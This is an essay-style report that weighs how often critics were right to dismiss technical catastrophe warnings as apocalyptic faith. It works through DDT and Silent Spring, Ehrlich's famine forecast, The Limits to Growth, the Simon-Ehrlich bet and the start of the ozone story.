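# Technical catastrophe warnings dismissed as apocalyptic faith: how often the dismissal was right

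## What does it mean to dismiss a warning as apocalyptic faith?

Scientists and engineers sometimes warn that a large harm will follow unless people act. Critics answer many of these warnings with counter-evidence. They answer others by comparing them to religious prophecy, saying that the warners are preaching the end of the world and presenting a faith as a finding. Critics have said this of warnings about famine, resource exhaustion, the ozone layer, nuclear winter, climate change, the Y2K computer bug and pandemics, and they now say it of warnings about artificial intelligence. The value of this reply depends on how often the critics who gave it were right, which is harder to establish than either side tends to assume.

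The best-known version comes from the novelist Michael Crichton. In *Remarks to the Commonwealth Club* (2003), he told a San Francisco audience that environmentalism had become "the religion of choice for urban atheists". He listed the parallels: Eden is the time when people lived in unity with nature, the fall is the pollution that followed eating from the tree of knowledge, a judgment day is coming, salvation is sustainability, and organic food is the communion wafer. The passage has been widely quoted, including by Joel Garreau in an essay for The New Atlantis on environmentalism as a religion.

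In a Caltech lecture eight months earlier, *Aliens Cause Global Warming* (2003), Crichton discussed a longer list of scientific warnings but called only the search for extraterrestrial intelligence a religion. The search relies on the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations are sending signals by multiplying the number of stars in the galaxy by a string of fractions (stars with planets, planets with life, and so on). Nobody can measure most of the terms, so the answer can be anything from billions to zero, and Crichton defines faith as firm belief in something for which there is no proof.

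Crichton then turns to nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the planet after a nuclear war. He says researchers again multiplied unknowns, but his accusation is now bad science in the service of policy, which he also levels at claims about second-hand smoke and global warming. Religious language returns mainly near the end, when Crichton says critics treated the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg as a heretic. That complaint is about how scientists behave, and it leaves open whether any forecast is false. GetReligion's *Crichton*, an obituary piece, describes the lecture in much the same way, as a charge that politics had contaminated science.

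The two speeches contain two kinds of rejection. Dismissal as faith means rejecting a warning because it, or the people who give it, resemble end-of-the-world religion. Ordinary dismissal means rejecting it on any other ground, such as weak evidence, cost or the warner's motives. Some ordinary dismissals are disgraceful, but researchers can at least test an objection like Crichton's to nuclear winter by measuring how much smoke a burning city makes.

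People who dismiss a technical warning as apocalyptic faith are usually comparing it to millenarianism, the belief that the present world will soon end in a total upheaval from which the faithful will be saved. Technical warnings tend to match the prediction of upheaval much more than the promise of salvation. A thinner ozone layer, for example, would burn people whether or not they believed the warning.

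### Shape, need and track record

Crichton's Commonwealth Club speech runs together three arguments that need quite different support.

One form of the dismissal holds that a warning shaped like a religious story is probably just a religious story. In a 2008 column for Project Syndicate, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky argued that forecasts of climate disaster, and the Club of Rome's 1972 forecast of exhausted resources, follow the story of the Flood, in which human wickedness sets off a catastrophe that it may already be too late to stop. He also states in the column that climate change is a fact, so he evidently does not think the resemblance settles whether a warning is true.

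Having this plot counts against a warning only if warnings with it turn out false more often than warnings without it. We can't assume that they do, because any claim that people are causing a harm they could still prevent will contain a better past, a mistake, a penalty and a way out. A doctor's advice to a smoker contains all four, and so does Crichton's own speech. In his account, the campaign against the insecticide DDT begins the corruption of environmental science, tens of millions die, a new dark age threatens, and science offers "the only way out".

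Another argument is that environmentalists believe in doom because they need something to believe in. Crichton studied anthropology in college and concluded from it that nobody can remove religion from human societies, because religion suppressed in one form returns in another. This may well be true of some environmentalists, but it counts against their warning only if the need to believe also explains the evidence. That need can explain why a book about catastrophe sells, but not a count of unhatched eggs, unless the person counting invented them. The argument is stronger when a warning rests on little besides expert judgment, since the judgment of a forecaster who wants a certain answer deserves less weight.

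The argument from need also has a testable consequence. Crichton describes a man on the sidewalk whose placard announces the end of the world, and who paints a new date when the old one passes. If warners believe in catastrophe because they need to, they should act like that man and keep their claims when measurements contradict them. Some do and some don't, so one has to check each case.

Crichton also argues from a record of failed predictions: the world would run out of oil, then of all natural resources; 60 million Americans would starve in the 1980s, according to the biologist Paul Ehrlich; and half of all species would be gone by 2000. This argument is inductive and needs no theory of religion, but it does need a fair list. Such a list, like any published count of failed predictions, must include the warnings that came true, quote each forecast accurately, and compare like with like.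 Crichton's list contains only misses, and he quotes loosely (the number of starving Americans is 60 million in one speech and 65 million in the other).

Crichton's own Caltech lecture supplies some of the missing entries, which are sound warnings that respectable people dismissed. To attack scientific consensus, he recounts how Alexander Gordon in 1795, Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1843 and Ignaz Semmelweis in 1849 told doctors that childbed fever was infectious. By his account, the profession did not agree until the twentieth century, and women kept dying in the meantime.

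### How to score a dismissal

A warning usually bundles several claims together, and a critic can be right about one of them and badly wrong about the next. So it helps to split each warning into four before asking who was right:

1. Mechanism: does the proposed cause really produce the harm?
2. Size: how much harm?
3. Timing: when?
4. What happens without action: does the harm arrive if people carry on as they were?

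A dismissal counts as right about a claim only if the harm would not have happened even if everyone had followed the dismissal. It is not enough that the harm did not happen. The possible verdicts are right, wrong, partly right and undecided, the last for questions that have no good answer yet. People who dismiss a warning as faith seldom say which of the four claims is false, so this report scores the advice their remark implies, which is to carry on.

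Averted harm is harm that did not occur because people acted on a warning. It makes a sound warning look like a false alarm to anyone who checks only the outcome. In a false alarm, the harm would not have occurred even if nobody had acted, so telling the two apart requires asking what would have happened if people had ignored the warning.

People whose warnings were wrong can also claim that they prevented the catastrophe, so that claim needs its own evidence. For example, *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, tells how the London physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a pump on Broad Street, and says the epidemic came under control after the pump's handle was removed. Snow was right about how cholera spread, but he conceded that cases had already fallen steeply before the handle came off, so it is doubtful that removing it ended the outbreak.

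Better evidence comes from experiments on the mechanism, and from places that did not act. Carson uses the second kind in discussing Dutch elm disease, which beetles carry from tree to tree. Urbana, Illinois, began spraying against the beetles in 1953, and by 1959 its university campus had lost 86 per cent of its elms. Syracuse, New York, lost nearly 3,000 elms between 1951 and 1956, then started removing diseased wood, and its losses fell below 1 per cent a year. Such a comparison is about the best one can hope for in most of these disputes, though it isn't a controlled trial and Carson picked the towns.

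Forecasts of what will happen if a stated condition holds need to be judged separately, because if the condition is never met, the forecast is untested rather than refuted. This applies to forecasts by a warning's critics as well as to the warning itself. According to Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*, the main American manufacturer of DDT publicized a prediction by the plant scientist Norman Borlaug that without DDT and pesticides modern agriculture would fail and mass starvation would follow. The United States gave up DDT for most purposes in 1972, and nobody starved for lack of it. But farmers kept using other pesticides, so the larger part of Borlaug's forecast, about farming without pesticides, remains untested.

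### *Silent Spring* as a worked example

In *Silent Spring*, Carson (1962) argued that DDT and related chemicals were poisoning birds, fish and possibly people. The book closely fits Crichton's template. It opens with a fable about an American town living "in harmony with its surroundings". A white powder falls, hens brood but no chicks hatch, children die within hours, and no birds sing. Carson writes that the people had done it themselves. The dedication quotes Albert Schweitzer's prediction that man will end by destroying the earth.

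Critics noticed the resemblance at once. Writers still repeat the line that Carson was "a fanatic defender of the cult of the balance of nature", but it is unclear who said it. *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring* (Krupke, Prasad and Anelli, 2007) attributes it to Robert White-Stevens, an executive at American Cyanamid and the industry's chief spokesman, citing Linda Lear's biography of Carson. The paper adds that the president of Montrose Chemical, the largest producer of DDT, said the same thing, citing a 1962 New York Times report by John M. Lee. Bill Moyers Journal's *Rachel Carson* prints the line next to that report, dated 22 July 1962, without naming a speaker. Greenpeace credits White-Stevens. Both men may have used the line, but the dated source points to Montrose. If so, the remark came about two months before the book went on sale.

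The trade press was less uniform than the quotation suggests. On 14 July, Chemical Week's *The Chemicals Around Us* (1962) told the industry that it could not dismiss Carson as a crank, since she was a biologist with a long career in government. Chemical Week's *Nature Is for the Birds* (1962), an editorial published two weeks later, lumped opponents of pesticides with antivivisectionists and opponents of fluoridation. It called some of them cultists and traced their "creed" to Rousseau and the noble savage, as Crichton would four decades later, but it expressly exempted Carson from the label. Its real objection was that pest control means weighing risks against benefits, and that a crop of wheat may be worth the loss of a few songbirds.

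Carson complained in a speech that winter that critics were calling her "a priestess of nature" and the devotee of a mystical cult. She used the same tactic in her book, which describes pest control as a "crusade" whose leaders show "fanatic zeal" and mocks the idea that the salvation of the elms lies at the end of a spray nozzle. Her opponents also predicted catastrophe. White-Stevens warned on television that if people followed Carson's teachings, "the insects and diseases and vermin would once again inherit the earth", and Monsanto sent out 5,000 copies of a parody in which a ban on pesticides brings famine and plague.

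"Cult" was a poor description of Carson's position. She says that there is an insect problem and a need for control, and she calls the balance of nature fluid and ever shifting. The New Atlantis' *Reading Rachel Carson* notes that she accepted selective spraying of roadside plants and favored using radiation to sterilize male insects.

Ordinary dismissals varied in quality. Some were slurs. Environment & Society Portal's *The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist* records that the former agriculture secretary Ezra Taft Benson said Carson was "probably a communist". Others had substance. A reviewer named Davis, whom Krupke and colleagues cite, complained in 1964 that her book left out the successes of chemical control in farming and public health. Davis also checked 23 of its more striking examples and figures, and found the facts essentially correct but heavily selected and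 sometimes interpreted loosely.

Carson's claims about birds and about human cancer deserve separate scores. The verdicts below are on the dismissal, not on Carson.

| Claim | Birds | Human cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | DDT builds up in birds and stops them breeding. Dismissal wrong | Pesticides cause tumors, directly or by damaging the liver. Undecided |
| Size | Eagles and robins are near extinction. Dismissal partly right | A disaster like one that had struck hatchery trout. Dismissal right |
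| Timing | The decline is already under way. Dismissal wrong | No date given. Undecided |
| Without action | Eagles go on failing to breed. Dismissal wrong | The toll of cancer grows. Undecided |

Carson's evidence on eagles was good. Charles Broley, a retired banker, had been banding young bald eagles on the Florida coast since 1939. In the early years he found about 125 active nests a season and banded about 150 young. In 1957 he found 43 occupied nests and eight eaglets, so the yield fell from roughly 1.2 young per nest to 0.2. Counts like these cannot identify a cause, but experiments can, and James DeWitt of the US Fish and Wildlife Service fed DDT to quail through the breeding season. The adults survived and laid normal numbers of fertile eggs, but few hatched, and more than half of the chicks died within five days. Even so, Carson wrote that the cause of the eagles' decline was "not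 yet definitely known".

Carson identified the right chemical but gave an incomplete account of how it harmed birds. She thought poison stored in the yolk killed the embryo. *I Want My DDT* (2014), a W.H. Freeman textbook chapter, attributes the breeding failure in birds of prey to DDE, which forms as DDT breaks down. DDE made the shells so thin that mothers crushed their eggs when they sat on them. Crichton told the Commonwealth Club that DDT "did not cause birds to die". That has some truth if it means only that DDT was not killing adult eagles outright, but it is false as a claim about whether DDT was causing nests to fail.

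The bald eagle came off the federal list of threatened species in 2007, thirty-five years after the DDT ban. The recovery alone would be weak evidence of averted harm, because the law also gave eagles and their habitat more protection in those years, but it is strong evidence when combined with the shell-thinning mechanism. Alaska kept a large eagle population throughout, so ignoring Carson would probably have eliminated the eagle from much of the rest of the country without making the species extinct.

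The critics were right about the robin. Carson wrote that the eagle, "like the robin", seemed to be on the verge of extinction. Robins did die on sprayed campuses and streets, but the species was never close to vanishing. White-Stevens was right to scoff, but his evidence was bad. He claimed that robins had increased by nearly 1,200 per cent in two decades, using raw totals from the Audubon Society's Christmas count, which go up whenever more people go out to count. According to the Environment & Society Portal, scientists refuted the argument soon after it appeared in a journal in 1964.

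Carson had much less evidence about cancer. Laboratory animals had developed liver tumors after exposure to DDT, and Food and Drug Administration scientists were unsure how to classify the tumors. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute was willing to call DDT a carcinogen. Carson also described an indirect route, in which pesticides damage the liver, the liver stops clearing estrogens from the blood, and the excess estrogen causes tumors. She acknowledged that medical opinion was divided on whether this happens in people. The question is still unsettled. Lear's introduction to the 2002 edition of Carson's book described the argument over pesticides and human cancer as still acrimonious. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans, based on limited evidence from people and stronger evidence from animals. Crichton's flat statement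 that DDT "is not a carcinogen" goes well beyond the evidence.

The American Cancer Society estimated that 45 million living Americans would eventually develop cancer, but critics such as the science writer Matt Ridley quote the passage containing that figure as Carson's forecast. The Society had projected the existing rate forward and attributed none of the cases to pesticides. Carson's real forecast of disaster was conditional and came from Hueper. In 1961 liver cancer was widespread in American trout hatcheries, and in some areas it struck practically every fish over three years old. Hueper said that unless people controlled carcinogens in the environment, the stage would be set for "a similar disaster to the human population". Researchers later traced the trout tumors to aflatoxin, a mold toxin in their feed.

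The human disaster was probably not averted by cutting pesticide use. DDT did leave the American market, but Lear calls the failure to reduce pesticide use one of the major policy failures of the environmental era. The condition in Hueper's forecast therefore largely held, and nothing resembling the trout epidemic followed. There is also only limited evidence that DDT itself harmed farm and factory workers, despite decades of heavy exposure. A critic who said in 1962 that no such catastrophe was coming was right, though one who said there would be no additional cancers at all may or may not have been.

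None of this accounts for the deaths that Crichton attributes to heeding Carson. He thinks tens of millions of people, mostly children, died of malaria that DDT would have prevented. According to the Environment & Society Portal, mosquitoes had become resistant by the early 1970s because farms overused DDT, and the World Health Organization reluctantly stopped using it against malaria for that reason. The Portal is openly hostile to the campaign against Carson, so its account should be read with some caution. But *Silent Spring* does describe insects evolving resistance to one spray after another, and Lear notes that the American ban did not cover exports, which makes it hard to blame that ban for tens of millions of deaths abroad.

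Carson's chapters on birds and cancer follow the same fable and use the same vocabulary, but her critics did far worse on birds than on cancer. A reader in 1962 could not have used the religious tone to tell which chapters to trust. The hatching experiments would have been a better guide. Robert Rudd, a California zoologist whose work on pheasants Carson cites, reached the same conclusions in a 1964 book for scientists, without a fable. Two years later, the ecologist Frank Egler remarked, in a passage Krupke and colleagues quote, that Carson's opponents could find no fault with Rudd's standing or style and had largely chosen to ignore him.

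## Were the forecasts of mass famine and resource exhaustion wrong?

The forecast of mass famine was wrong by a wide margin. The forecast of resource exhaustion is harder to judge, because much of what people remember as a prediction was an arithmetical illustration, and the actual forecast is for later this century.

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968) wrote in *The Population Bomb* that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The first edition, which Smithsonian Magazine quotes, put the famines in the 1970s. In the 1971 revision, Ehrlich extended this to "the 1970s and 1980s".

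A year before Ehrlich's book, the brothers William and Paul Paddock made a similar forecast in *Famine 1975!*. They expected a "Time of Famines" within a decade and thought the United States would have to choose which hungry countries to leave to starve (Daily Maverick, 2016). Ehrlich reached far more people. According to The Conversation, his book sold more than two million copies and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* over twenty times.

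*The Population Bomb* also contains some imagined futures, which Ehrlich labelled as scenarios. Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) conceded in *The Population Bomb Revisited* that these "were way off, especially in their timing". But the sentence about hundreds of millions of deaths is a flat prediction with dates, not a scenario.

The main conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) was a conditional forecast. If growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by about 2072, and the most likely result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". The forecast came from World3, a computer model that links population, food, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the model in a project for the Club of Rome, an informal group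 of about seventy industrialists, scientists and officials.

*The Limits to Growth* presents twelve runs of its model, according to *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018). In the best known, the "standard run", nobody changes course, and major disruption begins in the first half of the twenty-first century, according to Resilience (2022). Other runs relax one limit at a time, and the system usually runs into another. In one of them, population stops growing in 1975, but industry keeps expanding until depletion "brings a sudden collapse of the industrial system", as the book's caption puts it.

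### Growth against a fixed supply

Both books start from exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by a constant percentage each year. It doubles in roughly 70 years divided by that percentage. World population was growing at 2.1 per cent a year in 1970, fast enough to double in 33 years. Meadows and colleagues illustrate the danger with a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. It covers only half the pond on day 29, so an owner who waits until then has one day left to act.

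Meadows and colleagues estimated that the earth has at most 3.2 billion hectares of potentially arable land, and that each person needs about 0.4 hectares for food and another 0.08 for houses and roads. On those figures, the land can support roughly 6.7 billion people, which a population of 3.6 billion growing at 2.1 per cent a year would reach in about 29 years. They therefore wrote that there would be a desperate land shortage before 2000 if land needs per person and population growth stayed as they were. Doubling the yield of every field would delay the shortage by only about 30 years.

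They treat minerals in the same way. Suppose a known reserve would last *s* years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r*. Adding up the growing annual use until it equals the reserve gives a lifetime of

T = ln(rs + 1) / r

Chromium reserves would have lasted 420 years at constant use. With use growing by 2.6 per cent a year, the formula gives 95 years, and only 154 with five times the reserves. The formula gives 9 years for gold, 20 for oil and 21 for copper.

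Critics have often quoted these short lifetimes, unfairly, as failed predictions that the world would run out of gold by about 1980 and oil by about 1990. Meadows and colleagues wrote that actual availability would depend on much more complicated factors, and they modelled chromium again with rising extraction costs, better mining technology and substitution by other metals. In that model chromium lasted 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only 20. They did make one strong prediction, that most of the important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially, no matter how optimistic the assumptions about discoveries and technology.

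The most extreme calculation of this kind predates both books. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisits a forecast of overpopulation by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. They noticed that the population had grown faster than exponentially, because the percentage growth rate kept rising. If growth is proportional to the square of the population, the population follows the curve C / (T − t), which becomes infinite at the date T. Fitted to past data, the curve put T on a Friday the thirteenth, partly to the researchers' amusement. The day passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The curve had described centuries of history quite well, but the growth rate peaked within a decade of the paper's publication, so the curve stopped fitting soon after it was proposed.

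### Doom merchants

This literature was already drawing complaints in 1970, when Britain's Chief Alkali Inspectors, who policed industrial air pollution, attacked "prophets of doom who predict the more bizarre kinds of human catastrophe". *World's end* (Barr, 1970) quoted the phrase mainly to mock the inspectors' calm.

The best-known reply was *The doomsday syndrome*, by the editor of Nature, John Maddox (1972). According to its back cover, humanity is not about to succumb to pollution, starvation and overcrowding. Maddox's main complaint, as summarized in Law & Liberty's *Paul Ehrlich's False Gospel*, was that scientists such as Ehrlich projected current trends indefinitely and concluded that catastrophe must follow. Apart from the religious word "doomsday" in the title, this is an ordinary dismissal, and it identifies the real weakness in the famine forecast. Maddox kept using such vocabulary.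 In *Doomwatching in the leisure age*, Maddox (1972) thought it refreshing that the physicist Dennis Gabor refused to be mesmerized by the exhaustion of raw materials, and in *Doom merchants*, Maddox (1975) discussed "doomsday literature" as an established genre.

In *Predicting the future*, the journalist Christopher Booker (1972) explicitly compared the debate to religion, and could hardly think of another subject on which people argued from such different premises. But he was criticizing every camp, and he allowed that the "doom-criers" might be right. *The Limits to Growth* does quote scripture, but the verse from Luke that opens its chapter on physical limits is about counting the cost before building a tower, not about the apocalypse.

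The most useful criticism of World3 came from a group at the University of Sussex, whose 1973 book appeared in America as *Models of Doom*. They pointed out that the model lets population and industry grow exponentially, while technology mostly improves in single steps that growth then overtakes. When they also let resource discovery, recycling and pollution control improve by a percent or two every year, the collapse was postponed or avoided. The forecast therefore depends on whether technology can keep improving at that pace, and running the model can't settle this because the rate of improvement is one of its inputs.

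### What happened to food

Famines killed roughly 3 to 4 million people in the 1970s and 1 to 2 million in the 1980s, according to estimates compiled by Joe Hasell and Max Roser of Our World in Data. That is about 8 deaths a year per 100,000 people in the 1970s and about 3 in the 1980s. Even if "hundreds of millions" means only two hundred million, Ehrlich's forecast was some fifty times too high for the 1970s, the decade he first named. The deadliest famine of the century, in China, had ended several years before he wrote.

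Ehrlich did not accept this. In a letter that Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism* reproduces, he claimed that at least 200 million people had starved since 1968, citing United Nations figures on child deaths from hunger and malnutrition. But Meadows and colleagues had already put deaths due directly or indirectly to malnutrition at 10 to 20 million a year around 1970. At that rate, 200 to 400 million people would have died over the following two decades even if conditions had not worsened. Counting deaths this broadly supports Ehrlich's number, but it makes his warning a description of conditions that already existed.

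His other prediction is a better test because it required the world death rate to rise. The rate instead fell from about 13 per 1,000 people a year in the late 1960s to about 10 in the late 1980s, and was below 8 by the 2010s.

Food production per person rose by 26.5 per cent over forty years, according to CEI's *The Real Population Bomb*, an op-ed from a free-market advocacy group, and United Nations figures for calories show a similar rise. In developing countries, the undernourished share of the population fell from about a third around 1970 to 16 per cent in 2010. The number of hungry people barely changed, at around 900 million, because the population grew so much.

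CEI also argues that none of the famines since 1968 occurred because world food production fell behind population. This looks right. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Bangladesh had a famine in 1974 even though it had more food per person than in the surrounding years. Laborers had lost their wages because of floods and could not afford rice after its price rose.

Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, down from about five in the late 1960s, and population growth has slowed from 2.1 per cent a year to less than 1 per cent. Meadows and colleagues had expected around 7 billion people in 2000, but the actual population was 6.1 billion.

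### Did the Green Revolution avert the famine?

Ehrlich's defenders can reply that the famine would have come without the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice together with fertilizer and irrigation.

The success of the Green Revolution refutes Ehrlich's own forecast, because he said the deaths would come in spite of any crash program. The work also began before his book appeared, so the book could not have started it. Norman Borlaug began breeding wheat in Mexico in 1944. The International Rice Research Institute opened in the Philippines in 1960 and released its most famous variety in 1966. India imported 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed that same year, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 17 million in 1968. An American aid official coined the phrase "Green Revolution" in March 1968, two months before *The Population Bomb* went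 on sale.

The reply is more persuasive for earlier warnings. The Rockefeller Foundation and the American government paid for this research partly because they feared that population would outrun food, and two failed monsoons in India in the mid-1960s heightened that fear. In a 2003 paper in Science, Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin used a model to estimate that without the new varieties, people in developing countries would have eaten 13 to 14 per cent fewer calories by 2000, and tens of millions more young children would have been malnourished. The breeders deserve credit for preventing such a large harm, but it is well short of what Ehrlich described.

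Higher yields took two decades of publicly and charitably funded work, and lead, one of the pollutants that Meadows and colleagues charted, declined after governments took it out of gasoline. Maddox's optimism therefore needs qualifying. According to the reviewer Dixon, he believed that some of the difficulties would more or less take care of themselves because people are adaptable. But his book's back cover also calls for devoting "more energy to solving our problems", so he was not advising people to do nothing.

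Acting on the famine warning also did harm. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objects to a posthumous tribute in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that called Ehrlich a visionary. Demsas points out that Ehrlich wanted Washington to pressure India to sterilize men who had enough children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments. Indian officials sterilized about eight million people in one year spanning 1976 and 1977, many under duress, though the government had its own reasons for doing so. Brazil never adopted a national policy of reducing births, yet its fertility fell from about six children per woman to under three in three decades.

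### Simon's mechanism and the bet

As a young ecologist, Ehrlich studied butterflies, whose numbers tended to boom and then crash spectacularly (*Green ground revisited*, Times Higher Education, 1998). The economist Julian Simon thought that people differ from butterflies because they respond to prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it or recycle it, producers look for more, and inventors have a reason to find substitutes. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), Simon argued that this process usually leaves people better off than if the shortage had never occurred, and that human ingenuity is the resource that ultimately matters.

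Meadows and colleagues accounted for prices, as their chromium model shows. The deeper disagreement is over their estimates of how much ore exists. They started from known reserves and multiplied by two or five, which assumes that reserves roughly measure what the earth holds. But a reserve is the ore that companies have found and can mine profitably at current prices, and they have little reason to confirm deposits they won't need for fifty years. By the formula, copper would last 21 years, or 48 with five times the reserves. Mines have since produced more copper than the known reserve of 1970, and the known reserve is now about three times as large as it was then.

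The price mechanism Simon relied on has limits too. Prices ration food by ability to pay, which is how people starved in Bangladesh, and nobody pays a market price for dumping waste into the air. Simon also overstated his case when he wrote in 1995 that existing technology could support an ever-growing population for seven billion years. At 1 per cent growth a year, people would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe within about 17,000 years.

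In 1980 Julian Simon challenged Paul Ehrlich to pick any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September they bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1980 dollars ten years later, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

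Simon won the bet partly through luck. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran it in 2010 over the ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The actual bet began when prices were high after the commodity boom of the 1970s, and a cartel that had been propping up the price of tin collapsed halfway through. Metal prices over a single decade are weak evidence about resource exhaustion and no evidence about famine.

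In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on fifteen trends over the next decade, including higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, less cropland per person and less tropical forest. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak later found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead on the trends with enough data to judge. Not every trend on the list is necessarily bad, though, since cropland per person falls when better yields let farmers feed more people from the same field.

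### Checking the model against the data

Several researchers have compared World3 with what happened after 1972, and *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* cites studies that found support for the model's key features. In *The Limits to Growth model*, Herrington (2022) describes a comparison of data with four scenarios. "Business as usual" ends in a collapse caused by resource depletion. "Business as usual 2" starts with twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. "Comprehensive technology" assumes rapid innovation and ends in a milder decline, and in "stabilized world" people deliberately limit growth. Herrington found that "business as usual 2" and "comprehensive technology" fit the data best and "stabilized world" fit worst.

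Herrington's comparison supports collapse much less than it seems to. The four scenarios stay close together until about 2020, so data up to then can show that the model describes growth reasonably well, but not what follows growth. Scenarios with a milder decline and with a collapse fit the data about equally well. Herrington also used a version that the modelers had recalibrated in 1992 and extended in 2004, so the comparison only partly tests what they published in 1972. The original standard run has done worse. It projected that industrial output per person would fall from about 2015, which has not happened.

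The book's pollution projections were more accurate. Meadows and colleagues reported a projection that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached that level in about 2005.

The verdicts below are again on the dismissal.

| Claim | Mass famine | Exhaustion and collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Population outgrows the food supply. Dismissal partly right | Depletion and pollution force industry to shrink. Dismissal partly right |
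| Size | Hundreds of millions starve. Dismissal right | Population and industry fall steeply. Undecided |
| Timing | The 1970s, later the 1970s and 1980s. Dismissal right | Within a century of 1972. Undecided |
| Without action | The deaths come whatever anyone does. Dismissal right | Collapse follows if trends continue. Undecided |

Critics who dismissed the forecasts were only partly right about the mechanism, because the arithmetic behind the forecasts was sound. If yields had stayed at their 1960 level while population more than doubled, people would have starved. The critics were right that yields, reserves and birth rates would change.

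Dismissing the famine warning in 1968 would not have caused the deaths Ehrlich predicted, because carrying on as before included continuing to breed better crops. The collapse forecast may never be properly tested, because it assumed that growth trends would continue unchanged. The population growth rate has already fallen by more than half, though industrial output is still climbing. If output per person is still rising in 2072 and metals are still cheap, the critics will have been right to reject at least the forecast's date.

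## Was the ozone warning sound?

The ozone warning was sound. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would thin the ozone layer, and they were right about both the chemistry and the danger. Their estimates of ozone loss were much less reliable, as were everyone else's for the next decade. But unlike the forecasts of famine and collapse, their warning depended on reactions chemists could measure in a laboratory and gases they could look for in the atmosphere.

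CFCs are nontoxic and nonflammable and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and, above all, spray cans. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock measured one of them, CCl₃F, in air samples on a voyage from England to Antarctica. Rowland (1995) recalled in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that the atmosphere held roughly as much of it as industry had ever made, so apparently nothing was removing it. Lovelock and two colleagues wrote in Nature in 1973 that its presence posed no conceivable hazard. According to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, Rowland thought the sun's ultraviolet light should break CFCs apart. He was surprised that they persisted, so he wanted to know where they ended up.

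### How a spray can thins the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, 15 to 50 kilometers up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise burn skin and damage DNA. Molina and Rowland's argument went as follows:

1. CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere. Rain does not wash them out, the usual oxidizing chemicals do not break them down, and the sunlight that gets that far passes through them. A molecule lasts for somewhere between 40 and 150 years.
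2. Some of them drift up to 25 or 30 kilometers, above most of the ozone. Harsh ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide then meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Industry was releasing nearly a million tons of CFCs a year. According to *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times profile, Rowland came home late one night in 1973 and told his wife that the work was going very well, but that "it just means, I think, the end of the world."

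CFCs take years to rise to the ozone layer, so the damage lags behind the emissions. Rowland and Molina (1975) wrote in *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment* that if people stopped emitting CFCs only once they could see the ozone thinning, the loss would get worse for a while and remain significant for a century or more.

Their 1974 paper in Nature gave no percentage for the loss. That September Rowland told reporters that 10 per cent of the ozone layer would be lost within 50 years if production kept growing by 9 per cent a year, as Science News' *Freon* (1974) reported. The 1975 paper estimated that about 1 per cent had been lost so far and that 15 to 20 per cent eventually would be if emissions stayed level. Later writers have often omitted or misstated these conditions. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* gives the original estimate as 7 to 13 per cent in 15 years, while Reason's *The Hole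 Story* gives the same percentages over 100 years.

### Science fiction, missionaries and the KGB

The CFC industry fought the theory from the start. Manufacturers called it "purely speculative". Masters, citing a July 1975 issue of Chemical Week, reports in *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* that the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, called it "a science fiction tale...a load of rubbish...utter nonsense". EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* attributes a similar phrase to an unnamed senior DuPont official. The industry's public relations firm arranged a month-long American tour for Richard Scorer, a British expert on air pollution, who called Molina and Rowland "doomsayers" and said they had accumulated only theories. According to the Los Angeles Times, the head of an aerosol company suggested in August 1977 that the attacks on CFCs were being "orchestrated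 by the Ministry of Disinformation of the KGB".

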